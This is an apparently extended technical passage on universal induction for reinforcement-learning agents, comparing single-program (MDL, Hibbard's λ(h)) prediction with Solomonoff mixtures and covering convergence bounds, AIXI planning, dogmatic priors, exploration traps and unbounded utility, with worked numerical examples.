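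The agent can do better by searching in order of length. Whenever it finds a program with a lower total, it can lower the length limit to that total, because any longer program would have a higher total. It finds the coin at 10 bits with a total of 50, which lowers the limit from 52 to 50. It finds the rule at 25 bits with a total of 43.8, which lowers the limit to 43. There are about 2^44 strings of up to 43 bits, so the search is 512 times smaller than with the limit of 52.

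Most of the remaining work goes into proving that the rule is the best program. The agent finds the rule after checking at most 2^26 strings, about 67 million, which takes a little over a minute at a million strings a second. Checking the remaining strings of up to 43 bits takes more than six months. A practical system would give up the guarantee of finding the best program and look for good candidates in other ways, such as having a language model write them. On a universal machine, the limit on length still holds, but the search can get stuck on a candidate that never finishes running.

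### How the selected program can be wrong

Even a complete search can return a poor model. In the most familiar case, the history is short and a table scores best. In the illustration, the coin always scores two bits better than the table, but only because the coin program is short. If the coin program took 13 bits instead of 10, the table would score one bit better than the coin at every t, and would also score better than the rule for the first 24 observations.

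A loop program has to output something once its record runs out, perhaps 0 forever. An agent that used the table would then be certain of a prediction it had no evidence for. The first 1 would rule out that table, but another table with one more entry could replace it and be just as certain about the next observation. A designer can check for this by comparing the total for λ(h) with the length of the table. If the total is only a bit or two shorter, the agent has found little or no regularity in its history.

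The language must also stay fixed as the history grows. Grünwald shows why with Markov chains, which here are programs that predict each observation from the last k observations. If we choose the chain that fits best and ignore its length, then with n observations we typically get a chain with k = n − 1 that gives the whole sequence a probability of 1. Counting the chain's length normally prevents this. But suppose the designer uses a different code for each n, and the code for n gives the same length to every chain with k = n − 1 whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. The method then picks whichever of these chains fits best, so it memorises the data however large n is.

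A language can also use too many bits for probabilities. Suppose the agent estimates an error rate from 1,000 observations. The observed rate is one of 1,001 possible fractions, so writing it exactly takes about 10 bits. Grünwald explains that this is more precise than necessary. A precision of about 1/√n is enough for n observations, which takes about half of log2 n bits for each probability, or 5 bits here. Five bits give 32 evenly spaced values, so an observed rate of 10% is at most 1/64 from the nearest one, and the rounding adds at most about two bits to the encoded data.

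The excess adds up in programs with many probabilities. Hibbard's two-state program has twelve, so using 10 bits for each instead of 5 makes it 60 bits longer. At a gain of 0.27 bits per observation, the agent would keep the simpler program for over 200 more observations, even if the two-state program were better.

Two programs can also have the same total. At t = 20 the coin has a total of 30 bits, and so would a 30-bit deterministic program that fitted all 20 observations. The choice matters because the coin gives each possible next observation a probability of 1/2, while the deterministic program is certain of one of them. Poland and Hutter suggest breaking ties in favour of the larger prior weight, and Vitányi and Li choose the less complex hypothesis. Under the length prior, both rules favour the coin. If the programs also have the same length, the agent can use any fixed order, such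 as alphabetical order.

Near-ties are more common, and no such convention settles them. After 30 observations and 3 errors, the rule leads the coin by 0.9 bits. If the next observation is another error, it adds 3.3 bits to the rule's total and one bit to the coin's, so the coin retakes the lead. The agent's confidence in the rule's next prediction then drops from 90% to 50%.

### Noise in the program

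Noise causes a more persistent error when every program is deterministic, because the shortest program that fits the data must also reproduce the noise. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, analyze how this affects predictions. Their learner sees m labelled examples, all with different inputs, and chooses the shortest program that reproduces every label. The labels follow a rule h*, except that noise flips each one with a fixed probability.

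A program consisting of h* and a list of exceptions would predict new labels almost as well as h* does, because new inputs would rarely be on the list. But the list has to identify each exceptional input, which can take many bits. A shorter program replaces the list with a function that decides pseudo-randomly, for each input, whether to flip the answer given by h*. The function depends on a number called a seed, and the program contains a seed for which the flips happen to match the noise in all m examples. With 10% noise, about 0.47 bits of seed per example are enough for such a seed to exist.

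On new inputs, the function still flips 10% of the answers, independently of the new noise. The program is wrong when either the noise flips the label or the function flips the answer, but not both. This happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, while h* alone would be wrong 10% of the time. Manoj and Srebro prove that the error rate of the shortest fitting program approaches this value as m grows, however simple h* is.

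Allowing stochastic programs helps surprisingly little. Such a program can specify h* and an error rate and leave the noise in the data, but the noise takes about 0.47 bits per example whether it is encoded as data bits or as seed bits in a deterministic program. The only saving is the overhead of the pseudo-random function, which grows with the logarithm of m.

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, show that the two-part code length can still fail badly when errors don't behave like independent noise. If some predictor with a prior weight of at least 0.1 is wrong 10% of the time, the predictor with the shortest two-part code can have an error rate approaching 28% under the worst combination of language and data source, and more data won't lower it. This result concerns separate labelled examples,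 not an agent's history. It is consistent with Poland and Hutter's proof that two-part predictions converge to the true probabilities, because they assume that the true distribution is among the hypotheses.

Zhu and Srebro also prove that giving more weight to program length removes the problem. If the learner multiplies the length by a factor proportional to √m before adding the data bits, its error rate approaches or falls below that of the best short predictor. A constant factor isn't enough, however large, and a factor proportional to m can penalize length so heavily that the learner does no better than guessing.

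The extra weight makes the agent slower to accept a correct program. In the illustration, the rule is 15 bits longer than the coin and saves 0.53 bits per observation. If the agent multiplied program lengths by √t, the rule would start to score better than the coin after about 800 observations instead of 29. A smaller multiple of √t would shorten the delay, but a designer can't use the theorem to choose a suitable multiple for a history of a given length without already knowing the length of the program they are looking for.

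## Keeping one program, averaging over all, or sampling

Solomonoff induction averages the forecasts of all programs, weighted by their posterior probabilities, as Lang explains in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. People often describe it as finding the shortest program that reproduces the data and predicting with it, but that is a different method. Hibbard's λ(h) does use a single program.

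The coin, the rule and the lookup table from the previous section show the difference. After 20 observations, their posteriors were 0.77, 0.04 and 0.19. Suppose that the table prints 0 once its entries run out, and that the agent is about to take action a. The coin gives a 1 a probability of 0.5, the rule 0.9 and the table 0. Since λ(h) is the coin, its forecast is 0.50. The mixture's forecast is

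0.77 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0 = 0.42.

If the agent takes action b instead, the mixture's forecast of a 1 drops to 0.39, because the rule has a little weight and predicts a 0. The coin's forecast stays at 0.50.

Averaging doesn't always give the better forecast. The argument for it is based on total error over many predictions. If the rule is the true program, the correct forecast after action a is 0.9, and the single program's forecast of 0.50 is closer to that than the mixture's 0.42. After 40 observations, the rule has 98% of the posterior, and the single program forecasts 0.90 and the mixture 0.89. If λ(h) has posterior p, the two forecasts can differ by at most 1 − p, because the other programs have only that much weight.

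### Dominance

The mixture gives a history the probability that appears as P(h) in Bayes' theorem. Call it ξ(h):

ξ(h) = Σ_q 2^-|q| P(h|q).

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. For every program q,

ξ(h) ≥ 2^-|q| P(h|q).

This property is dominance. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

−log2 ξ(h) ≤ −log2 P(h|q) + |q|.

The mixture's total log loss is at most |q| bits more than program q's. Sterkenburg uses this bound, which came up earlier in comparing reference machines, and it holds wherever the data come from.

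With the three programs, the mixture's log loss after 40 observations is 43.7 bits, if we count prior weight that no program uses as lost. The rule's log loss is 18.8 bits. The difference is just under 25 bits, the length of the rule. That length is the most extra loss the mixture can incur from not knowing the rule in advance, so the difference can grow by at most another 0.02 bits.

### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

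If one of the programs really does generate the observations, dominance also limits how far the mixture's forecasts can be from the true probabilities. Let the observations be bits, let μ be the true distribution, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest program. The argument has four steps:

1. At each step, the mixture's expected extra log loss compared with μ is the relative entropy between their forecasts, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.
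2. The squared errors in the forecasts of 0 and 1 add up to no more than this relative entropy, measured in natural logarithms.
3. By dominance, the extra log loss over all steps is at most K(μ) bits, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural logarithms.
4. If the forecasts of 0 and 1 add up to 1, their errors have the same size, so each contributes half of the total.

Therefore

Σ_t E[(ξ(1|h_t) − μ(1|h_t))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ),

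where h_t is the history before step t and E is the average over histories that μ generates. Solomonoff published this result in 1978. For an environment with a 20-bit program, the bound is about 6.9 for all predictions together, even if there are infinitely many.

Since the total is finite, the errors tend to zero with probability 1. An error of more than 0.1 contributes more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 693. But Poland and Hutter caution that the squared errors need not shrink steadily, so we can't say when the large errors will occur.

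Because it holds only "with probability 1", the theorem allows exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal mixtures, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. A computable environment produces such a sequence with probability 0. For an agent, the theorem covers the histories it experiences, not the results of actions it never takes.

### Why a single program can do much worse

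Predictions from λ(h), rechosen after each observation, also converge to the true probabilities if the true distribution is among the hypotheses. But Poland and Hutter's bound on the summed squared error, counting both symbols, is 21 × 2^K(μ). Halving it to count only the forecasts of a 1 gives a bound of about 11 million for a 20-bit environment, compared with 6.9 for the mixture.

One of their examples, retold here with a lamp, shows how an error that large can happen. Suppose there are 1,024 programs, each ten bits long. One predicts that the lamp will stay lit forever. The others predict that it will go dark for good, each at a different step from 1 to 1,023. The lamp in fact stays lit.

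All the programs that fit are tied. If the agent breaks ties alphabetically, and the programs with earlier switches come first, it starts with the program that predicts darkness at step 1. When that prediction fails, the agent moves to the program that predicts darkness at step 2, which is also wrong. It makes 1,023 errors in a row before it reaches the true program.

The mixture gives darkness a probability of 1/1,024 at the first step, 1/1,023 at the second and so on, reaching 1/2 only at step 1,023. Its squared errors add up to about 0.64, and its total log loss is 10 bits.

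The same difference appears with any deterministic programs. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) compares learning by elimination with a weighted majority vote. If the true program is number m in order of length, an agent that keeps one program at a time can make m − 1 errors, because each error may eliminate only one rival. Each error by the weighted majority eliminates programs with at least half of the remaining weight. If the true program is 20 bits long, the majority vote therefore makes at most 20 errors, while elimination could make about a million.

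Dominance doesn't guarantee that λ(h) predicts well. The largest product 2^-|q| P(h|q) satisfies the same inequality as the mixture, so the two-part code for a completed history is at most |q| bits longer than the code based on any program q. For compressing past data, one program therefore has the same guarantee as the average. But a predictor has to choose its program before it sees the next observation. At every step in the lamp example, some ten-bit program describes the whole history including the next observation, but the agent has chosen a different program.

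Poland and Hutter also study a predictor that finds the best program separately for each possible next observation and compares the resulting products. In the lamp example, light and dark each have a ten-bit program at each of the first 1,023 steps, so this predictor gives each a probability of 1/2. This is better than predicting darkness with certainty, but the errors still grow in proportion to the number of programs. The method also needs a separate search for each possible observation.

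A large total doesn't always mean large individual errors. In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, the true program outputs fair coin flips, and the alternatives output flips that land heads with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on towards 1/2, all with equal prior weight. With a million alternatives, the summed squared error from keeping a single program is at least about 12,000. But the error after n observations falls roughly as 1/n for an extremely long time, which they consider tolerable in practice. The lamp example is the worrying one because each forecast is completely wrong.

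They also report conditions under which the error falls quickly. One set requires that the observations be independent draws from the same distribution and that the sum of w^α over the prior weights w be at most 1 for some α below 1. Doubling the penalty on length, which gives a prior of 2^-2|q|, meets the second condition with α = 1/2, by Kraft's inequality. Nobody has shown that doubling the penalty is enough for environments in general, and the lamp example rules out a guarantee with no conditions.

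Keeping one program also carries a risk that shows up under log loss but not under squared error. Suppose there are two programs with equal prior weights, a fair coin and one that always prints 0, and the coin is the true one. If the first observation is 0, λ(h) becomes the program that always prints 0, which assigns probability 0 to a 1. Half the time the next observation is a 1, and the log loss is then infinite. The mixture assigns that 1 a probability of 1/6, so its loss is about 2.6 bits.

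### When the two methods agree

Hutter's 2009 paper proves that, in the long run, a single program can predict as well as the mixture. With probability 1, the total variation distance between the selected program's forecasts and the true ones tends to zero. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any event in the whole infinite future, such as the lamp never lighting again.

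The result requires a countable set of hypotheses that includes the true one, but the environment need not repeat itself or allow the agent to recover from mistakes. The proof uses the ratio of a program's likelihood to the likelihood under the true distribution, and this ratio converges to a limit with probability 1. If the limit is zero, the program eventually scores below the true one and stays there. If the limit is positive, the program's forecasts converge to the true ones. Because there are infinitely many programs, Hutter also shows that complicated ones are unlikely to keep becoming the top-scoring program.

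There is no limit on how long an agent can take to discover a mistake, though. Suppose one program predicts that the lamp stays lit forever and another predicts that it goes dark after n steps. If the second is right, an agent that prefers the first can't discover its mistake until step n, and n can be as large as we like. The mixture has the same problem with forecasts of the infinite future. For forecasts a fixed number of steps ahead, both methods have finite error bounds proportional to that number, and the bound for the single program is still exponentially larger.

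### When λ(h) is the true program

An agent can predict well without finding the program that generates its observations. Hibbard calls that program the true model q and asks separately when λ(h) is q.

His Proposition 4.2 says that almost all rivals can be ignored. For any ε > 0, there is a finite set of programs such that the probability of λ(h) lying outside it is less than ε, whatever the length of the history. To prove this, take a rival q′ and consider the histories on which it beats q. On each of them,

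P(h|q) < 2^(|q| − |q′|) P(h|q′).

For any fixed actions, the probabilities that q′ gives to histories of one length add up to 1. So under q, the histories on which q′ wins have a total probability of at most 2^(|q| − |q′|). A rival that is ten bits longer than the true program therefore wins with probability at most 1/1,024. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all programs have a finite sum, so we can set aside a finite number of rivals and make the chance that any of the others wins as small as we like. Poland and Hutter prove the stronger result that the same bound covers the chance that the rival ever catches up with the true program in an endless history.

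Proposition 4.3 covers the remaining rivals. Suppose some statistic of the history, such as the frequency of an observation, settles to one value under q and a different value under q′. If its spread shrinks to zero under both, the probability that λ(h) = q′ also tends to zero.

For example, suppose the rule is the true program, the coin is its rival, and the agent chooses its actions at random. Action a followed by a 1 makes up 45% of the steps under the rule and 25% under the coin. After enough steps, this frequency is above 35% in almost every history generated by the rule and below 35% in almost every history generated by the coin. The coin can then beat the rule only on a small share of histories.

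The proposition proves the limit but gives only a very loose bound on the time needed to reach it. Hibbard's proof takes a general bound on how often a statistic strays from its average and multiplies it by the coin's advantage in prior weight, which is 2^15 here. The resulting bound on the coin's chance of winning drops below 1 only after about 800,000 steps, although with a typical error rate the rule overtakes the coin after 29 steps.

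Some true programs can never be identified with certainty. One reason is that a program may pass through a state only once. Suppose one lamp in a hundred leaves the factory with a dead button and stays dark, and the true program includes this random draw. An agent with a dead lamp sees darkness at every step. The true program gives that history a probability of 0.01, while "always dark" is shorter and gives it a probability of 1. No later observation can reverse this, because the draw happens only once. So the probability that λ(h) is the true program never rises above 99%.

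Another failure occurs when a shorter program q′ gives every history the same probability as the true program q, because λ(h) is then never q. This can happen when q contains code that never runs.

Neither failure harms the agent's predictions for its own lamp. But an agent with a dead lamp that keeps only "always dark" doesn't consider that other lamps might work. Two programs that behave alike can also have quite different internal variables, which matters if anyone wants to read the agent's beliefs from those variables.

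The wrong program can also stay ahead without any unusual event. In a variation on a case from Poland and Hutter, the true program prints 0 forever and is three bits long. A one-bit rival assigns 1 a probability of 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. Its likelihood on an endless run of 0s never falls below about 0.288, so its product stays above 0.144, while the true program's product is 0.125. The rival therefore remains λ(h) forever, though its forecasts rapidly approach the correct ones. In other cases they construct, the selection switches between two programs forever.

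Hibbard concludes that λ(h) and the true program will behave very similarly if both belong to a restricted class. When the agent acts at random, each program in this class must eventually enter a single group of states that it never leaves, and in which it can get from any state to any other. The frequency of every finite sequence of actions and observations then settles to a fixed value. If another program in the class differs from the true program in any of these frequencies, its chance of being λ(h) tends to zero. The random actions are a serious limitation, since an agent with a goal will avoid some actions and may never produce the sequences that distinguish two programs.

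### How much weight the shortest program has

When several programs shared the earlier theory's prior weight of 0.4, λ(h) depended only on the heaviest of them. Splitting the weight this way can change which hypothesis is selected. Suppose that one 12-bit program describes the clock and sixteen 14-bit programs describe the toggle. The clock program has the largest single weight, so it is λ(h). But the toggle programs together weigh 16 × 2^-14 = 2^-10, four times as much as the clock program, so the mixture favours the toggle.

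Levin's coding theorem limits this effect for programs that print a finite object x and stop. Let m(x) be the total weight of all such programs. The theorem says that

2^-K(x) ≤ m(x) ≤ 2^c × 2^-K(x),

where c depends on the reference machine but not on x. The first inequality holds because the shortest program is one of those in the total. For the second, imagine a procedure that runs all programs side by side and adds up the weights of those that have printed each object. As the totals grow, it can reserve for each object a codeword of about −log2 m(x) bits, and Kraft's inequality ensures that there is room for all of them. The procedure and the codeword together form a program for x. If many long programs print x, a short one must therefore exist as well.

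The shortest program thus has at least 2^-c of the total weight. With c = 10, the guaranteed share is only about a thousandth.

An agent's history is also unfinished, and the exact theorem fails for programs that may keep printing after they produce a sequence. Poland and Hutter cite a 1983 proof by Peter Gács that no constant c works for every sequence with such programs. Lang similarly warns that a hypothesis's shortest description and the total weight of all its descriptions aren't always interchangeable.

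Allowing stochastic hypotheses restores a constant bound. Poland and Hutter consider the class of all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. The mixture over this class is itself in the class, so it has a program of some fixed length c′, and the best single hypothesis must have at least a fraction 2^-c′ of the total weight. But that hypothesis might be the mixture itself, in which case keeping one program means averaging over all of them. This can't happen with Hibbard's finite stochastic loop programs, because no program with fixed memory can reproduce the average over all of them.

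### Sampling a program or keeping several

An agent can also draw one program at random from the posterior. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Jan Leike and colleagues studied an agent that draws an environment, follows the best plan for it over a suitable period, and then draws again from its updated posterior. They proved that, on average, the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best achievable shrinks to zero over time.

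On average, the sampled forecasts equal the mixture's, but each draw commits the agent to a single program, which is useful for exploration. After 20 observations, an agent that keeps λ(h) would always plan with the coin, while a sampling agent would plan with the rule on about one draw in 27. On those draws, it would act as if its actions mattered and could find out that they do.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that keeps several programs as models of its environment. The agent adds models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Since pessimism discourages exploration, the agent sometimes hands control to a mentor, such as a human.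 Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of it asking for help tends to zero.

In the three-program example, a threshold of 0.9 gives a set containing the coin and the table. A threshold of 0.7 would leave only the coin, so the agent would plan with λ(h) alone. A threshold of 0.99 would add the rule to the coin and the table.

| Method | Programs used after 20 observations | Forecast of a 1 after action a |
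|---|---|---|
| Most probable program | Coin | 0.50 |
| Mixture | Coin, table and rule | 0.42 |
| Posterior sampling | One, drawn at random | 0.50, 0 or 0.90, with probabilities 0.77, 0.19 and 0.04 |
| Pessimistic set, threshold 0.9 | Coin and table | Anywhere from 0 to 0.50, depending on which is worse for the plan |

The mixture is the best choice for forecasting if the agent can compute it. A partial average is often enough, because leaving out programs with a total posterior of 0.01 and rescaling the rest changes any forecast by at most 0.01. But it is hard for the agent to know how much posterior it has left out, because it has to estimate the weight of programs it hasn't examined.

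A single program is easier to inspect and plan with than a mixture. If every hypothesis is a Markov decision process, the selected one is too, so standard planning methods apply. Hutter calls the mixture of such processes a "nightmare" to work with. Much of machine learning also keeps a single model. Poland and Hutter point out that training a neural network with a complexity penalty and predicting with that network alone is roughly a search for λ(h) within a limited class.

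Sampling suits an agent that can recover from its mistakes and needs to learn what its actions do. If a mistake could be permanent, the pessimistic set is safer, as long as the threshold is high enough to include a model that predicts the danger. In the example, an agent with a threshold of 0.9 would ignore any harm that only the rule predicts.

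## Choosing actions with a learned program

To choose actions, an agent needs a measure of what it wants as well as a forecast. Hibbard uses a utility function u(h), which gives every history a value from 0 to 1, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. Utility n steps in the future counts γ^n times as much as utility now. For AIXI, u(h) is the latest reward.

### The planning recursion

Write ha for history h followed by action a, and hao for the same history followed by observation o. Let ρ(o|ha) be the agent's forecast of o. The value of a history and the value of an action then depend on each other:

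v(h) = u(h) + γ max_a v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o|ha) v(hao)

The agent takes the action with the largest v(ha). The first line takes a maximum because the agent chooses its actions, and the second takes an average because it doesn't choose its observations.

The two steps have to alternate because the agent sees each observation before it acts again. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and the agent gets one guess and earns 1 if it is correct. Guessing now is worth 0.5. If γ is 0.9, looking first is worth 0.9, because the agent can then guess what it saw. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would get only 0.45 from looking first.

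The recursion produces a tree of possible futures. With two actions and two observations, the tree has about a million branches after ten steps.

The agent also needs either a limit on how far ahead it looks or a discount on later rewards. In an example from Hutter, √l consecutive days of work earn l days of holiday, and only holidays give reward. An agent that lives for 110 days does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. An agent with a longer life should work longer before resting, so one with an infinite lifetime and no discount keeps working and never receives any reward. A discount factor γ below 1 prevents this, but Hutter objects that it introduces an arbitrary time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps.

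### Planning with the mixture or with λ(h)

AIXI uses the mixture ξ for its forecasts. Hutter gives it a last step m and no separate discount, so at step k it takes the action

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k} max_{a_(k+1)} Σ_{o_(k+1)} ... max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m} (r_k + ... + r_m) ξ(h a_k o_k ... a_m o_m),

where r_k is the reward contained in observation o_k. This is the recursion written out in full. Hutter shows that it is equivalent to choosing the policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every history, with the largest

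Σ_q 2^-|q| V(π, q).

Here the sum runs over the programs that fit the history, and V(π, q) is the total future reward that policy π would earn if q were the environment.

Hibbard's agent instead uses ρ(h′) = P(h′|λ(h)) for every history h′ that continues h. It selects λ(h) once and uses it for the whole tree, then selects again after the next real observation. This makes planning simpler but removes one reason to explore. AIXI updates its forecasts along each branch, so it can value an action for revealing which program is right. Hibbard's agent plans as if λ(h) were certain to be correct, so it can value information about hidden states within λ(h), but not information that would lead it to replace λ(h).

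### Good predictions and bad choices

Suppose action a pays 0.6 at every step and only two programs fit the history. They agree about a but disagree about b:

- The prize program predicts that b pays 1 at every step.
- The trap program predicts that after a single b, every action pays 0 forever.

The mixture values b at the posterior probability of the prize program, so AIXI tries b only if that probability is above 0.6.

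| Length of the trap program | Value of b under the mixture | AIXI's choice | Value of b under λ(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit shorter than the prize program | 0.33 | a | 0 |
| Equal | 0.50 | a | 0 or 1, depending on how the agent breaks the tie |
| One bit longer | 0.67 | b | 1 |

If the programs are equally long, AIXI takes action a at every step. Both programs assign probability 1 to each reward of 0.6, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities always equals the ratio of their priors.

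Solomonoff's convergence theorem holds for the actions AIXI takes, and in this case AIXI makes no errors in predicting the results of action a. To choose well, it also needs accurate predictions for action b. Hutter recognised this gap and defined a class of "uniform" environments, in which the error for any alternative action is at most a constant times the error for the action taken. He acknowledged that some relevant environments aren't in this class.

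The example also shows why the invariance theorem guarantees so little for an agent. Changing the reference machine so that one program becomes one bit longer can add only about one bit to a predictor's total loss, but here it permanently changes the agent's action. An agent that stays with action a when the prize program is true loses 0.4 per step forever, and one that tries action b when the trap program is true loses 0.6 per step.

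AIXI does not explore here because the trap is permanent. Suppose instead that b might give a reward of 0 for one step, after which the agent could return to a. If the two programs were equally long, trying b would be worth a steady reward of 0.5 + 0.3γ per step, which exceeds 0.6 when γ is above 1/3. Even if the pessimistic program were one bit shorter, AIXI would try b at γ = 0.9, because b would be worth 0.69. Hibbard's agent would not try b, because its λ(h) would be the pessimistic program and nothing it saw after taking a would change that.

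Learning from actions can be slow even without traps. Hutter considers environments in which one action out of N always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0. With 1,024 possible actions, any agent can fail up to 1,023 times, because each failure rules out only one action. A predictor that saw the correct answer after its first mistake would make no more mistakes. In general, the number of errors can grow like 2^K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the true environment, so K(μ) alone cannot give a useful bound on an agent's errors.

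### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter turn the trap into a general method for making AIXI follow almost any policy. Take a computable policy π, a mixture ξ and a small number ε. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after any other action. They call this outcome "hell". The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

ν and ξ make the same predictions as long as the agent follows π, so the posterior weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). With rewards between 0 and 1, a different action can earn a reward only if ν is false, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). If following π is worth more than ε, AIXI follows π.

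With ε = 0.1, ν has a weight of 0.91 and no deviation is worth more than 0.091. An agent receiving a reward of 0.11 per step would therefore never try another action, even one that gave a reward of 1. In a prediction task with a reward of 1 for each correct bit, Leike and Hutter can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. This method fails if the agent cares only about its next reward, because the threat of losing later rewards then has no effect.

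The machines behind these priors need not be as strange as Müller's U_bad, which had a million random bits built in. If π is a simple rule such as "do nothing", an ordinary machine can imitate the dogmatic one with a short interpreter. The dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one with about −log2 ε extra bits, or four or five for ε = 0.1. A limit on interpreter length therefore wouldn't reliably exclude dogmatic machines.

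Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to classes of environments that don't contain their own mixture. It pairs each environment with a second one that behaves the same way while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The prior gives the second environment much more weight than the first.

An agent that plans with λ(h) is even easier to trap. Suppose the language makes every twin one bit shorter than the original. While the agent follows π, the twin fits the history equally well, so λ(h) is always a twin. Every deviation then has a value of 0, and the agent follows π as long as it expects any reward from doing so.

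In 2003 Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal and offered several formal results in support. Leike and Hutter found that none of the proposed standards establishes that AIXI is objectively optimal in the class of all computable environments.

| Standard | What a policy must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | Every policy meets it |
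| Balanced Pareto optimality | Earn the highest value averaged over environments with the prior's weights | AIXI meets it only for its own prior |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | In every environment, its shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero | No policy meets it |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | In every environment, the average of this shortfall over time tends to zero | AIXI doesn't meet it, but some other agents do |

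Pareto optimality fails as a standard because every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival, some environment reproduces a history on which the two choose different actions, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's action and 0 forever after the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't Pareto-dominate the first policy.

AIXI learns to predict the value of the policy it follows. A Bayesian agent has a stronger guarantee if its mixture covers only Markov decision processes in which it can get from any state to any other. Its performance then approaches the best possible, provided that it looks further ahead as time passes. AIXI's mixture covers all computable environments, so this guarantee doesn't apply. Even in a Markov decision process, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI in any loop with a positive expected reward.

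### Optimism and added exploration

Leike and Hutter mention two remedies for too little exploration. One is optimism, which Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied in 2012. An optimistic agent plans with the most favourable environment it still considers possible. In the two-action example, it would assume that the prize program was true and try b straight away. If b gave a reward of 0, the agent would discard that program.

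The other approach is to add exploration that the agent's ordinary planning wouldn't recommend. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) does this and achieves weak asymptotic optimality for any choice of reference machine. An agent that samples programs from its posterior would also try b before long, since it would draw the prize program half the time.

All of these agents would end up with nothing if the trap program described the real environment. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If the trap program were ten bits shorter than the prize program, taking action b would have about a 99.9% chance of ruining the agent, but an agent that never tried b would fail the asymptotic standard in the prize environment.

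Part of the problem is that the standard compares the agent with the best any policy could do *from its current position*. Once the agent is in the trap, every policy earns 0, so the agent has no shortfall and counts as optimal. An agent that tries b therefore meets the standard in both environments, while one that stays with a fails in the prize environment. But when the programs are equally likely, trying b earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 earned by staying with a.

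No method of exploration can remove this conflict. Hutter's version has two environments. In one, taking action A first leads to reward 1 forever, and taking action B first leads to reward 0 forever. The other environment swaps the two actions, so any first action leads to reward 0 forever in one of them. To do well in both, the agent needs information from another source, such as a mentor who already knows which actions are safe.

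### Unbounded utility

The recursion assumes that utility lies between 0 and 1. Without such a limit, the average over programs may not exist, because payoffs can grow faster with program length than weights shrink. Adding twenty bits to a program divides its weight by about a million, but in an ordinary programming language those bits can be enough to raise the payoff it predicts from 10^9 to 10^(10^9).

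De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that unbounded utility can leave the expected utility of every policy undefined. His agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a lower bound that a program can calculate. Its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of observations and is "computably unbounded from above", which means that a program can examine the beginning of a sequence and certify a minimum utility for the whole, and that these minimums can be arbitrarily large.

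The proof compares how fast payoffs grow with how fast probabilities shrink:

1. Take any program that outputs a number N and stops. A fixed procedure can turn it into an environment that repeats the agent's past observations and then continues with a sequence worth at least N, whatever the agent does.
2. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. For any computable function f, B(n) is larger than f(n) for infinitely many n.
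3. The lower bounds on the environments' probabilities are computable, so a computable function can keep up with their reciprocals. Infinitely often, the payoff is therefore larger than 1 divided by the environment's probability.
4. Each of these environments adds at least 1 to the expected utility, and there are infinitely many of them.

The expected utility of every policy is therefore infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, expected utility is always undefined. More experience doesn't help, because the environments that cause this problem are consistent with everything the agent has seen.

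De Blanc suggests bounding utility as perhaps the simplest solution. He also mentions using fewer hypotheses, or a utility function that no program can compute. With a finite lifetime and finitely many possible observations, there are only finitely many histories, so the problem doesn't arise. Planning with λ(h) over a finite lifetime also avoids it, and a tiny chance of an enormous payoff under some other program has no influence.

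### Lost probability as death or ignorance

The other problem of value comes from programs that stop producing output. AIXI's formula adds up rewards only over observations that occur, so the probability lost to these programs contributes nothing to the total. If rewards are never negative, this is the same as assuming that the agent dies and receives 0 from then on. Hibbard instead rescales the forecasts, which amounts to ignoring the possibility that output stops.

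Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose a third treatment, in which the lost probability represents complete ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every probability distribution that gives each event at least the probability the semimeasure gives it, and values a policy by its lowest expected utility under any of them. The Choquet integral, a form of averaging that works when probabilities don't add up to 1, gives the same value.

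Their example of a "perilous" environment has two actions. Action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the payment. The reward at step t counts 2^-t, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. The value of always taking action 2 depends on what the agent makes of the silence:

- If silence means death, it is worth 2/3, so action 1 is better.
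- If silence means ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation pays 1 at every step. Action 2 is then worth 4/3 and is better.
- If the agent rescales the probabilities, the danger disappears and action 2 is worth 2.

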